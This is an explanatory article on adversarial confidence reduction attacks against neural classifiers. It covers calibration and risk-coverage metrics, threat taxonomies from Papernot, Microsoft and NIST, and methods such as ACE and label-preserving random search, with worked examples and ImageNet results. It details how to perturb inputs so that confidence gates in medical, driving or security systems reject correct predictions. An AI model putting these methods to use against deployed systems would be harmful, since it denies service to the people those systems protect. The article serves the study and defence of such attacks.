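# Confidence reduction attacks on classifiers

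## What confidence is for and what it means to attack it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "stop sign" or "yield sign", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Most modern classifiers also return a number expressing their confidence in the label, and many systems use that number to decide whether to act on the label. A confidence reduction attack alters the input slightly so that the classifier still returns the right label, but with lower confidence.

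Most research on altered inputs has focused on making a model predict the wrong label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, presented what they believed to be the first general method for distorting a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) followed with a broad study, *Calibration Attacks*, in which they call confidence reduction an "underconfidence attack". An overconfidence attack raises the confidence score, which does harm mainly when the predicted label is wrong. A mixed attack lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) uses the same terms for classifiers that work on graphs.

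In a confidence reduction attack, someone tampers with the input to lower the model's confidence and leaves the model itself unchanged. Fog or a dirty lens can also lower confidence, but without an attacker. The term also excludes the scheme in *Confidential Guardian* (2025), where a dishonest institution tampers with its own model to lower its confidence on chosen inputs, so that refusals look like caution.

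### From raw scores to a confidence

A neural classifier ends with one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and the sum runs over all classes. The class with the largest probability becomes the label, and that largest probability is the usual confidence score. Take a made-up classifier for three road signs, shown a stop sign before and after an attack:

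| Class | Logit, clean | Probability, clean | Logit, attacked | Probability, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4.0 | 0.844 | 3.0 | 0.545 |
| Yield | 2.0 | 0.114 | 2.6 | 0.365 |
| Speed limit | 1.0 | 0.042 | 1.2 | 0.090 |

The label is "stop" both times, but confidence has gone from 84% to 54%.

Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would not change the probabilities. The most useful difference is the margin, the gap between the chosen class's logit and the next highest. It is 2.0 on the clean image and 0.4 on the attacked one. The ratio between the top two probabilities is $e$ raised to the margin, so the probability of "stop" is about 7.4 times that of "yield" on the clean image but only about 1.5 times on the attacked one.

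To keep the label unchanged, the attack must leave the chosen class with the largest probability, so with $K$ classes its confidence cannot fall below $1/K$. This minimum is one third for three signs and 1% for a hundred classes. Confidence gets close to it only when all the classes have nearly equal probabilities. If two classes are nearly tied and the rest are far behind, confidence is still about 50%.

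### What systems do with it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give two standard examples of how confidence is used. If a car's detection network cannot confidently predict whether an obstruction is ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors when braking. If a diagnostic network has low confidence, a doctor should take over. The simplest such rule is a confidence gate, which accepts predictions above a threshold and refers or rejects the rest. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) evaluates one for cervical screening, where the classifier keeps the cases with the highest top probability and defers the others. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that grants loans only to the applicants whose repayment its model predicts with the most confidence.

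Gates are also used commercially. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a phishing page detector that sends inputs it marks as uncertain to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. The attackers presumably wanted their pages to be classified as legitimate, not to lower the detector's confidence, but the detector still marked these inputs as uncertain.

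A gate compares confidence scores with a threshold fixed in advance, so the scores should be at a suitable overall level. They should also be higher for correct predictions than for incorrect ones. Scores can meet either requirement without the other, and researchers measure the two with different tools.

### Level: calibration and ECE

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, a calibrated classifier gets 80 right. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

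$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions at 0.90 confidence and gets 54 right, then makes 40 at 0.65 and gets 22 right. Accuracy matches confidence in the first bin and is 0.10 lower in the second, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. An attacker then lowers the confidence of the first 60 predictions to 0.55 without changing any labels. Their accuracy is still 90%, so the gap in that bin is now 0.35 and the ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.25. Overall accuracy stays at 76%, so anyone who tracks only accuracy will miss the attack.

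For a mixed attack, Obadinma and colleagues prove that the ECE can be at most $1 - q/K$, where $q$ is the classifier's accuracy and $K$ is the number of classes. The ECE reaches this maximum when every correct prediction has the minimum confidence of $1/K$ and every wrong one has 100% confidence. A ten-class model that is 90% accurate could reach an ECE of 0.91.

An attack does not always raise ECE, though. Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. In one 110-layer image network, for example, average confidence was well above accuracy. Slightly lowering such a model's scores brings them closer to its accuracy. In the example above, lowering the second group from 0.65 to 0.55 would have reduced the ECE to zero. A mild attack can therefore make a model look better calibrated while pushing more of its correct predictions below the threshold.

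### Order: coverage, selective risk and AURC

Coverage is the share of inputs a gate accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if higher scores go with fewer errors, also lowers selective risk. Galil and El-Yaniv demonstrate this tradeoff on a small image classifier. Accepting only the 80% of images with the highest confidence lowers its error rate from about 5% to about 0.5%.

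The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) sums up the trade over all thresholds. Rank the $N$ predictions from most to least confident, compute the error rate $R_k$ among the top $k$ for every $k$, and take the mean:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

A lower curve is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that rejecting inputs at random gives a flat curve at the overall error rate, which is a useful baseline.

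Five invented predictions, four right and one wrong, are enough to show how an attack can hurt a gate with its threshold at 0.75:

| Prediction | Clean | All scores fall, order kept | Right ones fall below the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| B, right | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| C, right | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| D, right | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| E, wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
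| Coverage at 0.75 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| AURC | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

On clean inputs the gate accepts A to D and makes no mistakes. The five values of $R_k$ are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5. Their average is 0.04, compared with 0.20 for random rejection.

The middle column shows damage to level, where every score drops but the ranking stays the same. AURC is unchanged, yet the gate now rejects four out of five cases, three of which the classifier got right. An operator who understood what had happened could restore the old performance by lowering the threshold to 0.55, but only while every input is under attack. On clean traffic, the same threshold would accept E, the wrong prediction, which scores 0.60.

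The last column shows damage to the order of the scores, which no threshold can repair. A threshold of 0.59 accepts only E, which is wrong, so the error rate is 100%. A threshold low enough to restore 80% coverage gives an error rate of 25%. The operator does best by accepting everything, which returns the classifier's original 20% error rate but makes the score useless. Galil and El-Yaniv work out the same worst case for EfficientNet-B0, an image network trained on ImageNet. If the order of its scores were fully reversed, a user who set the threshold for 22% coverage would get only errors.

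A confidence reduction attack often does both kinds of damage, because the attacker seldom reaches every input. Suppose only C and D are attacked, and their scores fall to 0.54 and 0.52. E then ranks third, and AURC rises from 0.04 to 0.16, most of the way to its value for a random ranking. Lowering scores alone cannot push a wrong prediction such as E over a fixed threshold. To do that, the attacker must also raise E's score, which makes it a mixed attack, or wait for an operator to lower the threshold to clear the backlog.

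Evaluators who report only calibration or only ranking can miss problems with the other. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.80 for every input has an ECE of zero, but its scores are useless for choosing which cases to refer. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) therefore evaluates rejection with risk-coverage curves and does not treat ECE as a substitute. Softmax scores often rank predictions better than they estimate the probability that each is correct. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the top softmax probability to separate right predictions from wrong ones, but calls it misleading as a measure of confidence when viewed in isolation.

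AURC does not account for how serious an error is, so it counts a missed tumour the same as a needless recall. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical AURC even when their mistakes differ in severity, because the measure depends only on where the errors fall in the ranking.

### Where the attack sits among an adversary's goals

The usual list of attackers' goals comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The first goal is confidence reduction, which is to "reduce the output confidence classification (thereby introducing class ambiguity)". The second is misclassification, which means changing the output to any class other than the original. In targeted misclassification, the attacker produces an input, possibly just speckles, that the network assigns to a chosen class. Source/target misclassification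 starts from a specific input, such as a photograph of a particular stop sign, and makes the network assign it to the chosen class.

Confidence reduction fits this scheme awkwardly. Papernot and colleagues introduce all four goals as ways to get "an incorrect output classification", but a stop sign that the network labels "stop" with 54% confidence is still classified correctly. Their experiments test the hardest of the four goals, making the network assign handwritten digits to chosen wrong classes, but do not test confidence reduction. Three years later, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, still reported that the literature on such attacks had not explored confidence reduction.

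One reason may be that confidence reduction looked too easy to be interesting. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) calls it the easiest goal an adversary can have. Galil and El-Yaniv explain that it is easy because the attacker only has to move the input towards the boundary between two classes, not across it. The attack can also partly succeed. It does some damage as soon as one correct prediction has lower confidence than one incorrect prediction, whereas an attempt to change a label fails if the input stops short of the boundary.

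### Microsoft's severity ratings

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, brought the list into industrial practice. The document is Microsoft's guidance for security reviews of products that use machine learning, and the company still publishes it. Confidence reduction appears as variant 1d of "adversarial perturbation". The guidance describes inputs crafted to lower the confidence of a correct classification, "especially in high-consequence scenarios", likens the result to a non-persistent denial of service, and rates it "Important". With the road-sign example, the ratings compare as follows:

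| Goal | What happens to the stop sign | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | Still "stop", at 54% where it was 84% | Important |
| Misclassification ("random misclassification" in Microsoft's list) | Anything except "stop" | Important |
| Targeted misclassification | No stop sign needed: the attacker makes some image that comes out as "speed limit" | Critical |
| Source/target misclassification | This stop sign comes out as "speed limit" | Critical |

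Microsoft thus ranks a lowered score level with a random wrong label, while Papernot and colleagues rank it one step lower. The comparison with denial of service makes sense where a gate blocks low-confidence inputs. Legitimate inputs stop getting through, and service returns once the doctored inputs stop, because the model itself hasn't changed. The comparison makes less sense for the car that relies more on its other sensors, and no sense where no downstream system uses the score.

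Variant 1d also covers flooding administrators with "a large number of false positives" that they cannot tell from real alerts. The flood works by volume, and each false positive is a wrong label, often a confident one. A confidence reduction attack works on one input at a time, leaving the label right but lowering the confidence until the input fails the gate. Both attacks leave staff with a queue of cases that did not need them, but the remedies differ. Microsoft's suggested addition for 1d, limiting how many alerts a single source can raise, does nothing for a perturbed image that arrives on its own. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the flood as a separate technique, which seems the better arrangement.

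There is less agreement on whether a lowered score breaches integrity (the output is wrong) or availability (users cannot get the service). Papernot and colleagues treat it as an integrity violation. NIST's 2019 draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists it first among integrity violations but adds that availability violations may also involve it, when the output becomes unusable. *ConfGuard* (2026) tests a monitor that escalates to humans whenever sensor readings look unlike its reference data. An attacker who doctored the readings forced the monitor to abstain on 96% of queries, and the study classes this as an availability failure because the system dispatched nothing wrong. The monitor's score differs from softmax confidence, but an attack on either breaches both properties, since it makes the score wrong and denies the service to users whose access depends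 on it.

The "Important" rating dates from 2019. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a newer scheme that defines "input perturbation" as altering valid inputs so that the model produces incorrect outputs. Severity depends on what the attacker gains, such as another user's data. The scheme does not name confidence reduction. Microsoft's example of an incorrect output is a misclassified image, though a false confidence could arguably count too. NIST's 2025 definition of an evasion attack is also based on a change of class.

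### What the attacker knows and how much may change

Any measurement of these attacks depends partly on how much access the attacker is assumed to have. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, but researchers make it to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works internally. They can send it queries, build the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers, or do both.

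The information returned by queries matters more here than in ordinary attacks. An attacker who can see the system's confidence can watch it fall, but one who sees only labels can check that the label has held without knowing whether the confidence has moved. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box version works with labels alone by computing the change to the input on a group of substitute models and querying the target only for its label.

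The other assumption is the perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), the most the attacker may change any input value. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 lets a pixel at 0.500 move anywhere between 0.495 and 0.505. That is a change of about one level in an ordinary image file with 256 brightness levels. Each change is tiny, but the attacker may change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image at once.

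Other studies limit the change differently, and their figures can't be converted from one measure to another. Some cap the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes) and let individual pixels change more. Papernot and colleagues counted altered pixels. On average, they changed about 32 of the 784 pixels in a digit image, raising each to its maximum brightness.

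## How a small change lowers confidence and keeps the label

Once the budget is set, the attacker has a search problem: among all the inputs within ε of the original, find one that gets the same label with the lowest confidence. Obadinma and colleagues write this as constrained optimisation. Let $x$ be the input, $\delta$ the change, $k$ the label the classifier gives to $x$, and $p_j$ the probability of class $j$. The attacker solves

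$$\min_{\delta}\; p_k(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq k}\,p_j(x+\delta)$$

subject to two conditions: no input value moves by more than ε, and the label of $x+\delta$ is still $k$. The expression is the gap between the top two probabilities. For the stop sign in the earlier example, the gap was 0.73 before the attack and 0.18 after it. At zero the two classes tie, and any further push gives the input a new label.

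In ordinary evasion, the attacker wants a wrong label instead of keeping the original one. The simplest evasion method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the true label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in many small steps and trims the total change to fit the budget after each one. Both methods are designed to push the input across the decision boundary, where two classes tie. A confidence reduction attack usually pushes the input in the same direction but stops before the boundary, so researchers have mostly built these attacks by modifying evasion methods.

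The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) does not require the label to stay the same. It maximises or minimises whatever measure of uncertainty the system uses, though the experiments cover only minimising. Dropping the label condition makes less difference than one might expect. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) points out that predictive entropy, which measures how evenly probability spreads over the classes, rises as an input nears the boundary. With two classes, it peaks there. An attacker who maximises it has no reason to push the input far past the boundary, but the input may well end up just on the wrong side.

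### A linear example

Take a classifier with two classes whose margin is a weighted sum of the input values, $m = w\cdot x + b$. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a margin of 4 gives 0.982. Changing input value $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the margin by $w_i\delta_i$. To lower the margin as far as possible, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If that sum is 100, the attack does this:

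| Budget ε | Margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.500 (tie) |

In this example, the label changes when the perturbation reaches 0.04. An evasion attack with a budget of 0.03 therefore fails, but a confidence reduction attack with the same budget lowers the confidence by a quarter. A gate that rejects inputs with confidence below 0.95 would reject this input at a perturbation of only 0.02.

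Confidence falls slowly at first and then quickly. The first 0.01 of budget lowers it by three percentage points and the last 0.01 lowers it by 23, although each reduces the margin by exactly 1. Softmax is nearly flat close to 100%, so a very confident prediction can lose much of its margin before its confidence drops noticeably.

A sum of 100 is not large for an image, since it gives an average weight of only about 0.0007 across the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture. The attack works because all the small changes shift the margin in the same direction. If the weights were equal in size and the attacker moved each value up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the margin would typically shift by about 0.003, compared with 1 for the aimed attack.

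Over a small enough change to its input, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model. The gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each pixel, acts as the weights. An attacker who has the model can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass.

### ACE: one step, halved until the label holds

Galil and El-Yaniv call their method ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It takes each image through four steps:

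1. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted label and keep only the sign for each pixel.
2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by ε against its sign, which lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel by ε with its sign, which raises confidence.
3. Ask the classifier to label the changed image. If the label is the same, stop.
4. If the label has changed, halve ε and return to step 2. After 15 failed tries, give back the original image.

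Suppose the attacker runs ACE on the linear example with ε at 0.05. The first step takes the margin to −1 and flips the label. ACE then halves the step to 0.025, which keeps the label with a margin of 1.5, and stops with confidence at 0.818. A step of 0.039 would also have kept the label and would have lowered confidence to 0.525, so halving can leave much of the budget unused. In practice, with full access to ResNet-50, a standard image network, and a budget of 0.005, ACE used an average step of only 0.0022. Galil and El-Yaniv expect better results from shrinking the step more gradually over more tries, or from taking many small steps instead of one.

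Step 2 makes ACE a mixed attack, which lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones. Its published results combine the harm from both, so they overstate the harm an attacker could do by lowering confidence alone.

Step 2 also requires the attacker to know which predictions are correct. Someone attacking a lender can't know in advance who will default. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels. Or the attacker could ignore the true labels and raise confidence in every "approve" while lowering it in every "refuse", which might be enough to bankrupt the lender. An attacker who only wants to lower scores doesn't need true labels, because the classifier's own label is enough to work out which way to change the input. But lowering every score also lowers the scores of wrong predictions, which makes them easier for a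 gate to catch.

In the black-box version, the gradient comes from substitute models (ten separately trained copies of ResNet-50 in the main experiments). It only approximates the target model's gradient, and the approximation can get worse as the step gets longer. When a gate accepted 60% of images, MobileNetV2 and VGG16, two other image networks, made more errors under a budget of 0.005 than under one of 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the larger steps went past the region where the substitutes' gradient was still useful.

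Lowering the softmax score can also damage systems that use another measure of confidence. SelectiveNet, for example, has a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject. When it used VGG16 as its base, 0.67% of the predictions it accepted were wrong. ACE raised that to 7.72% by attacking the rejection output directly, and to 8.29% by attacking the softmax score. Galil and El-Yaniv say this is probably because attacking the softmax score affects the margin more directly.

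### Many small steps

Obadinma and colleagues built two iterative attacks. One needs no gradients and adapts Square Attack, an evasion method based on random search. On each try, the attacker changes a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if the gap between the top two probabilities has narrowed and the label is the same. The search ends when the gap is below 0.01 or after 1,000 tries. Square Attack normally starts with a pattern over the whole image, but Obadinma and colleagues removed that step because it tended to flip the label.

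This attacker can run the search without the model's parameters or the true label, but must see the model's probabilities. The search would therefore fail against a service that returns only labels.

The other attack adapts PGD, a gradient-based method, with ten steps and the same budget of 0.05. The steps that lower confidence fastest are also the most likely to flip the label, which must stay the same. Rejecting all of those steps would leave little progress, so the attack applies only part of each step, with a dropout rate of 0.95 when lowering confidence and 0.2 when raising it.

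The gradient attack often lowered confidence less than random search did, even though its attacker knows more about the model. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ResNet-50's average confidence fell from 0.916 to 0.747 under the gradient attack and to 0.465 under random search. On Caltech-101, another set of object photographs, however, the two attacks were about equal against ResNet-50, and the gradient attack was stronger against a Vision Transformer (ViT), a newer kind of image network. These white-box figures therefore reflect one rather clumsy way of keeping the label unchanged, and a better-designed gradient attack could probably lower confidence further.

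Both methods can push scores in either direction, which gives four types of attack. The figures below are for random search against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where the network is 88.1% accurate:

| Attack | What it does to the scores | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | Lowers all of them | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | Raises all of them | 0.124 | 0.996 |
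| Maximum miscalibration (mixed) | Lowers correct predictions, raises wrong ones | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | Moves each towards a random target between 1/K and 1 | 0.558 | 0.514 |

The overconfidence attack barely changes the ECE because the network was already confident and usually right. The random attack produces scores that look more natural than a mass of near-ties, but they carry little information about which predictions are correct.

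Only the mixed attack needs true labels, and they added little to the ECE, which was 0.606 for the mixed attack and 0.540 for the attack that lowers confidence on every image. The two attacks treat most images identically because 88% of predictions are correct. However, ECE understates the difference between them because it ignores how predictions rank by confidence.

### How large the calibration error can get

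To see why a mixed attack on a classifier with $K$ classes cannot push the ECE above $1-q/K$, split the predictions into correct and wrong. The correct ones make up a share $q$ and have an accuracy of 1. Their confidence can't go below $1/K$ without losing the label, so their gap is at most $1-1/K$. The wrong ones make up the remaining $1-q$ and have an accuracy of 0. Their confidence can rise to 1, for a gap of at most 1. Weighting each gap by its share gives

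$$q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)+(1-q)\cdot 1 \;=\; 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

Putting correct and wrong predictions in the same bin can't beat this, because inside a bin their errors partly cancel.

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the highest possible ECE is 1 − 0.881/100, or 0.991, but the attack reached only 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to the limited number of tries, but in their own tests the ECE levelled off at around 500 tries and changed little by 5,000. The attack's objective is a likelier cause, because the search stops once the top two classes are nearly tied, which can leave confidence at about 50%, far above the 1% minimum. If every correct prediction ended at 50% confidence and every wrong one at 100%, the ECE would be 0.56, close to the measured 0.606.

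An attack that only lowers scores aims instead to drop the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong, to $1/K$. *The Confidence Trap* proves that the ECE is then $q-1/K$. For this network that would be 0.871, compared with the 0.540 that the underconfidence attack achieved. The formula also means that the resulting ECE is higher for a more accurate classifier, because more of the lowered scores belong to correct predictions.

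### Flattening all the classes

*The Confidence Trap* criticises the top-two gap on the same grounds. For three classes, the outputs (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) both have a gap of 0.01, so the objective rates them equally, even though confidence is 50% in the first and 34% in the second. The objective also improves at a constant rate as the top class falls and its rival rises, however close the two are, so the last step can easily push the rival ahead and change the label by accident.

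The proposed replacement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform output, $\sum_k p_k \log(Kp_k)$, which is zero only when all classes have equal probability. It is about 0.36 for the first output and almost zero for the second. Its gradient shrinks as the probabilities even out, so the label is less likely to flip late in the attack. *The Confidence Trap* developed it for graph classifiers, but the formula does not depend on graphs.

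Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, also flatten the whole output but protect the label differently. Their attacker minimises a sum of two cross-entropies, where cross-entropy measures how badly an output matches a target:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{CE}(p,\ \text{true label})+\lambda\,\text{CE}(p,\ \text{uniform})$$

The first term pulls the output towards the true class and the second pulls it towards equal probabilities. The sum is smallest when the output is a weighted average of the two targets, which gives the true class a probability of

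$$\frac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda}$$

and puts it $1/(1+\lambda)$ ahead of every other class. With ten classes and λ = 5, the true class gets 0.25 and each of the others about 0.083. A larger λ lowers confidence further but also shrinks the lead: at λ = 10 it is only 0.09. Because the search never lands exactly on the minimum, a thin lead sometimes disappears. Cheng and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 on a small ResNet, saw accuracy fall as λ rose, and settled on 5.

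So the Inverse Adversarial Attack discourages a change of label without ruling it out. It also aims for the true label, whereas Obadinma and colleagues keep whatever label the classifier gave, so it can correct the label of a misclassified image. In one example, VGG19 classified a mosque as a water tower with 67.2% confidence, but classified the attacked image correctly with 4.7% confidence. Correcting a mistake is strange for an attack, but it suits the stated purpose of Cheng and colleagues, who wanted hard examples for training.

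On images that the network classifies correctly, the attack can reduce confidence to very low levels. With a budget of 0.03, it lowered ResNet-50's confidence in its label for a photograph of a Samoyed dog from 40.1% to 2.3% without changing the label. The top class can have a probability that low only if at least 44 classes share the total.

Cheng and colleagues' examples worked only on the network used to make them. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on three networks, counting underconfidence as negative. The gap ranged from −0.24 to −0.72 when they attacked a network with examples made on it, and was slightly above zero when they used examples made on another network. The underconfidence attacks of Obadinma and colleagues transferred better. Examples made on a ViT lowered ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.92 to 0.78 or 0.73, depending on the method.

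### Why lowering is easier than raising

Lowering confidence from 90% to 80% takes a much smaller change in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, than raising it from 90% to 99%, even though the two changes in confidence are similar in size. With two classes, the log-odds are the margin. At 90% they are 2.20. Getting down to 80% takes a change of 0.81, while getting up to 99% takes 2.40, about three times as much. In the linear example, those changes would need budgets of 0.008 and 0.024. Reaching exactly 100% would take an infinite change.

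Obadinma and colleagues measured the difference by selecting test images with confidence close to 90% or 80% and counting the queries needed to move each by ten points. The averages for CIFAR-100 were:

| Starting confidence | Change in log-odds, down / up | ResNet-50 queries, down / up | ViT queries, down / up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 / 2.40 | 8.5 / 36.5 | 20 / 884 |
| 80% | 0.54 / 0.81 | 6.5 / 9.8 | 8.8 / 55.8 |

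For ResNet-50, the change in log-odds predicts the number of queries quite well. From 80% confidence, both are 1.5 times as large for raising confidence as for lowering it. From 90%, the change in log-odds is 3 times as large for raising, and the number of queries is 4.3 times as large. The log-odds figure for raising from 90% assumes a finish at 99%, about where the ResNet-50 attacks ended.

They do much worse for ViT. The figure of 884 partly reflects the search's limit of 1,000 tries. Average confidence reached only 97.1%, so many runs must have ended without hitting their target. But starting from 80%, where the attacks did reach 90% on average, raising confidence still took six times as many queries as lowering it. Having many classes may contribute, because an attacker can lower confidence by strengthening any one of 99 rivals, but must reduce the rivals' combined share to raise it.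 That applies equally to ResNet-50, though, and the difference between the two networks remains unexplained.

Cheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that overconfidence is easier to cause than underconfidence. They compare against ordinary PGD, which may change the label. It can push an image across the boundary and deep into a wrong class, so accuracy collapses while confidence stays high. When the label had to stay the same, Obadinma and colleagues found that confidence was easier to lower than to raise in all twelve of their comparisons, across two networks, three datasets and both starting points.

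## How much confidence a change of a given size removes

The linear example started from a margin of 4, and its label flipped just past a budget of 0.04. An attacker who only wants the input to fail a confidence gate can use a smaller budget. How much smaller depends on the gate's threshold and the classifier's initial confidence.

### The share of a full flip

Call the threshold $t$ and the clean margin $m$. With two classes, confidence equals $t$ when the margin is $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$, which is 2.20 for a threshold of 90%. In a linear model, the margin falls in proportion to the budget, so the attacker needs this share of the budget that would flip the label:

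$$1-\frac{\ln\frac{t}{1-t}}{m}$$

| Clean margin | Clean confidence | Gate at 80% | Gate at 90% | Gate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 54% | 27% | 2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 65% | 45% | 26% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 83% | 73% | 63% |

For a given gate, the attacker always saves the same absolute amount of budget over a full flip, so the saving is proportionally smaller when the model is more confident. With a 90% gate, the attacker can skip the last 2.20 units of margin, which saves 0.022 of budget in the example. That is more than half of the 0.04 needed to flip a prediction with a margin of 4, but only about a quarter of the 0.08 needed at a margin of 8.

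With more than two classes, the formula gives an upper limit on confidence, because the other classes also receive some of the probability. The stop sign in the earlier example had a margin of 2.0 and a confidence of 84%, while a two-class model with the same margin would have had 88%.

Deep networks can be nearly linear along the path an attack takes, although they are not linear overall. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) moved 1,000 test images from each of two datasets in a straight line towards altered versions that the network misclassified. The logit of the wrong class rose almost in proportion to the distance moved, with a correlation above 0.9. This supports the formula for a single image, although the margin also depends on the logit of the right class.

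Comparing images is harder, because the margin may fall faster on one than on another. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, estimated how far each of 10,000 test images was from the nearest change of label and compared that distance with the margin. In most of the networks they tested, ranking the images by margin gave much the same order as ranking them by distance. The best rank correlation was 0.86, which means that the two rankings agreed on the order of about 93% of image pairs. The agreement was much weaker in two networks. All the networks tested had gone through adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that the distances may mean little for ordinary networks, where every image is close to a boundary. The operator of an ordinary network therefore can't assume that a high-margin image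 is hard to attack.

Margins also depend on the training method. Defensive distillation was meant to protect networks but mainly inflates their logits. Carlini and Wagner found that it raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482, while most of the changes needed to fool the network grew only modestly. At margins that large, the formula gives a share above 99%, so confidence would stay near 100% until the label was about to flip.

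### ACE on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on five standard networks, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Accuracy did not change at any budget. The table shows their black-box results as AURC multiplied by 1,000. The last column gives the value for a random ranking, which is the network's error rate.

| Network | Clean | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 | Random ranking |
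|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 78.8 | 185.1 | 300.9 | 223 |
| DenseNet161 | 66.8 | 81.0 | 209.8 | 359.7 | 229 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 104.3 | 236.9 | 317.8 | 282 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 207.8 | 298.2 | 265 |
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 | 240 |

The smallest budget has little effect on the first four networks. At 0.005 their confidence scores are much less useful but still better than chance, and at 0.05 they are worse than chance. ResNet50's scores are already far worse than chance at 0.005 and barely change after that. ResNet50 was an unusually easy target because the attacker's ten substitute models were also ResNet50s.

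An attacker with full access to the model can do the same damage with a much smaller change. On EfficientNetB0, Galil and El-Yaniv raised AURC to 291.5 with a budget of 0.0005, about the same as the black-box attack achieved with a budget 100 times larger. At 0.005, AURC reached 553.3. The worst possible AURC occurs when every error is ranked above every correct prediction. It equals $e(1-\ln e)$ for an error rate $e$, or 558 for this network, so the attack had reversed the ranking almost completely. If a user accepted only the 20% most confident predictions, nearly all of them would be wrong.

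The black-box attack on ResNet50 levelled off at 457, well below the worst possible value of 582. The white-box attack reached 555 with a tenth of the budget. ACE does more than lower confidence scores, so lowering them alone would probably do less harm.

### Why a larger budget can do less damage

A larger budget can make ACE less effective, even though it allows every change that a smaller one does and so would never hurt a perfect attacker. ACE takes a single step and keeps the first length it tries that preserves the label. In a linear model, the longest step that preserves the label also lowers confidence the most, but in a real network confidence may fall and then rise again along the same line, so a shorter step could have lowered it further.

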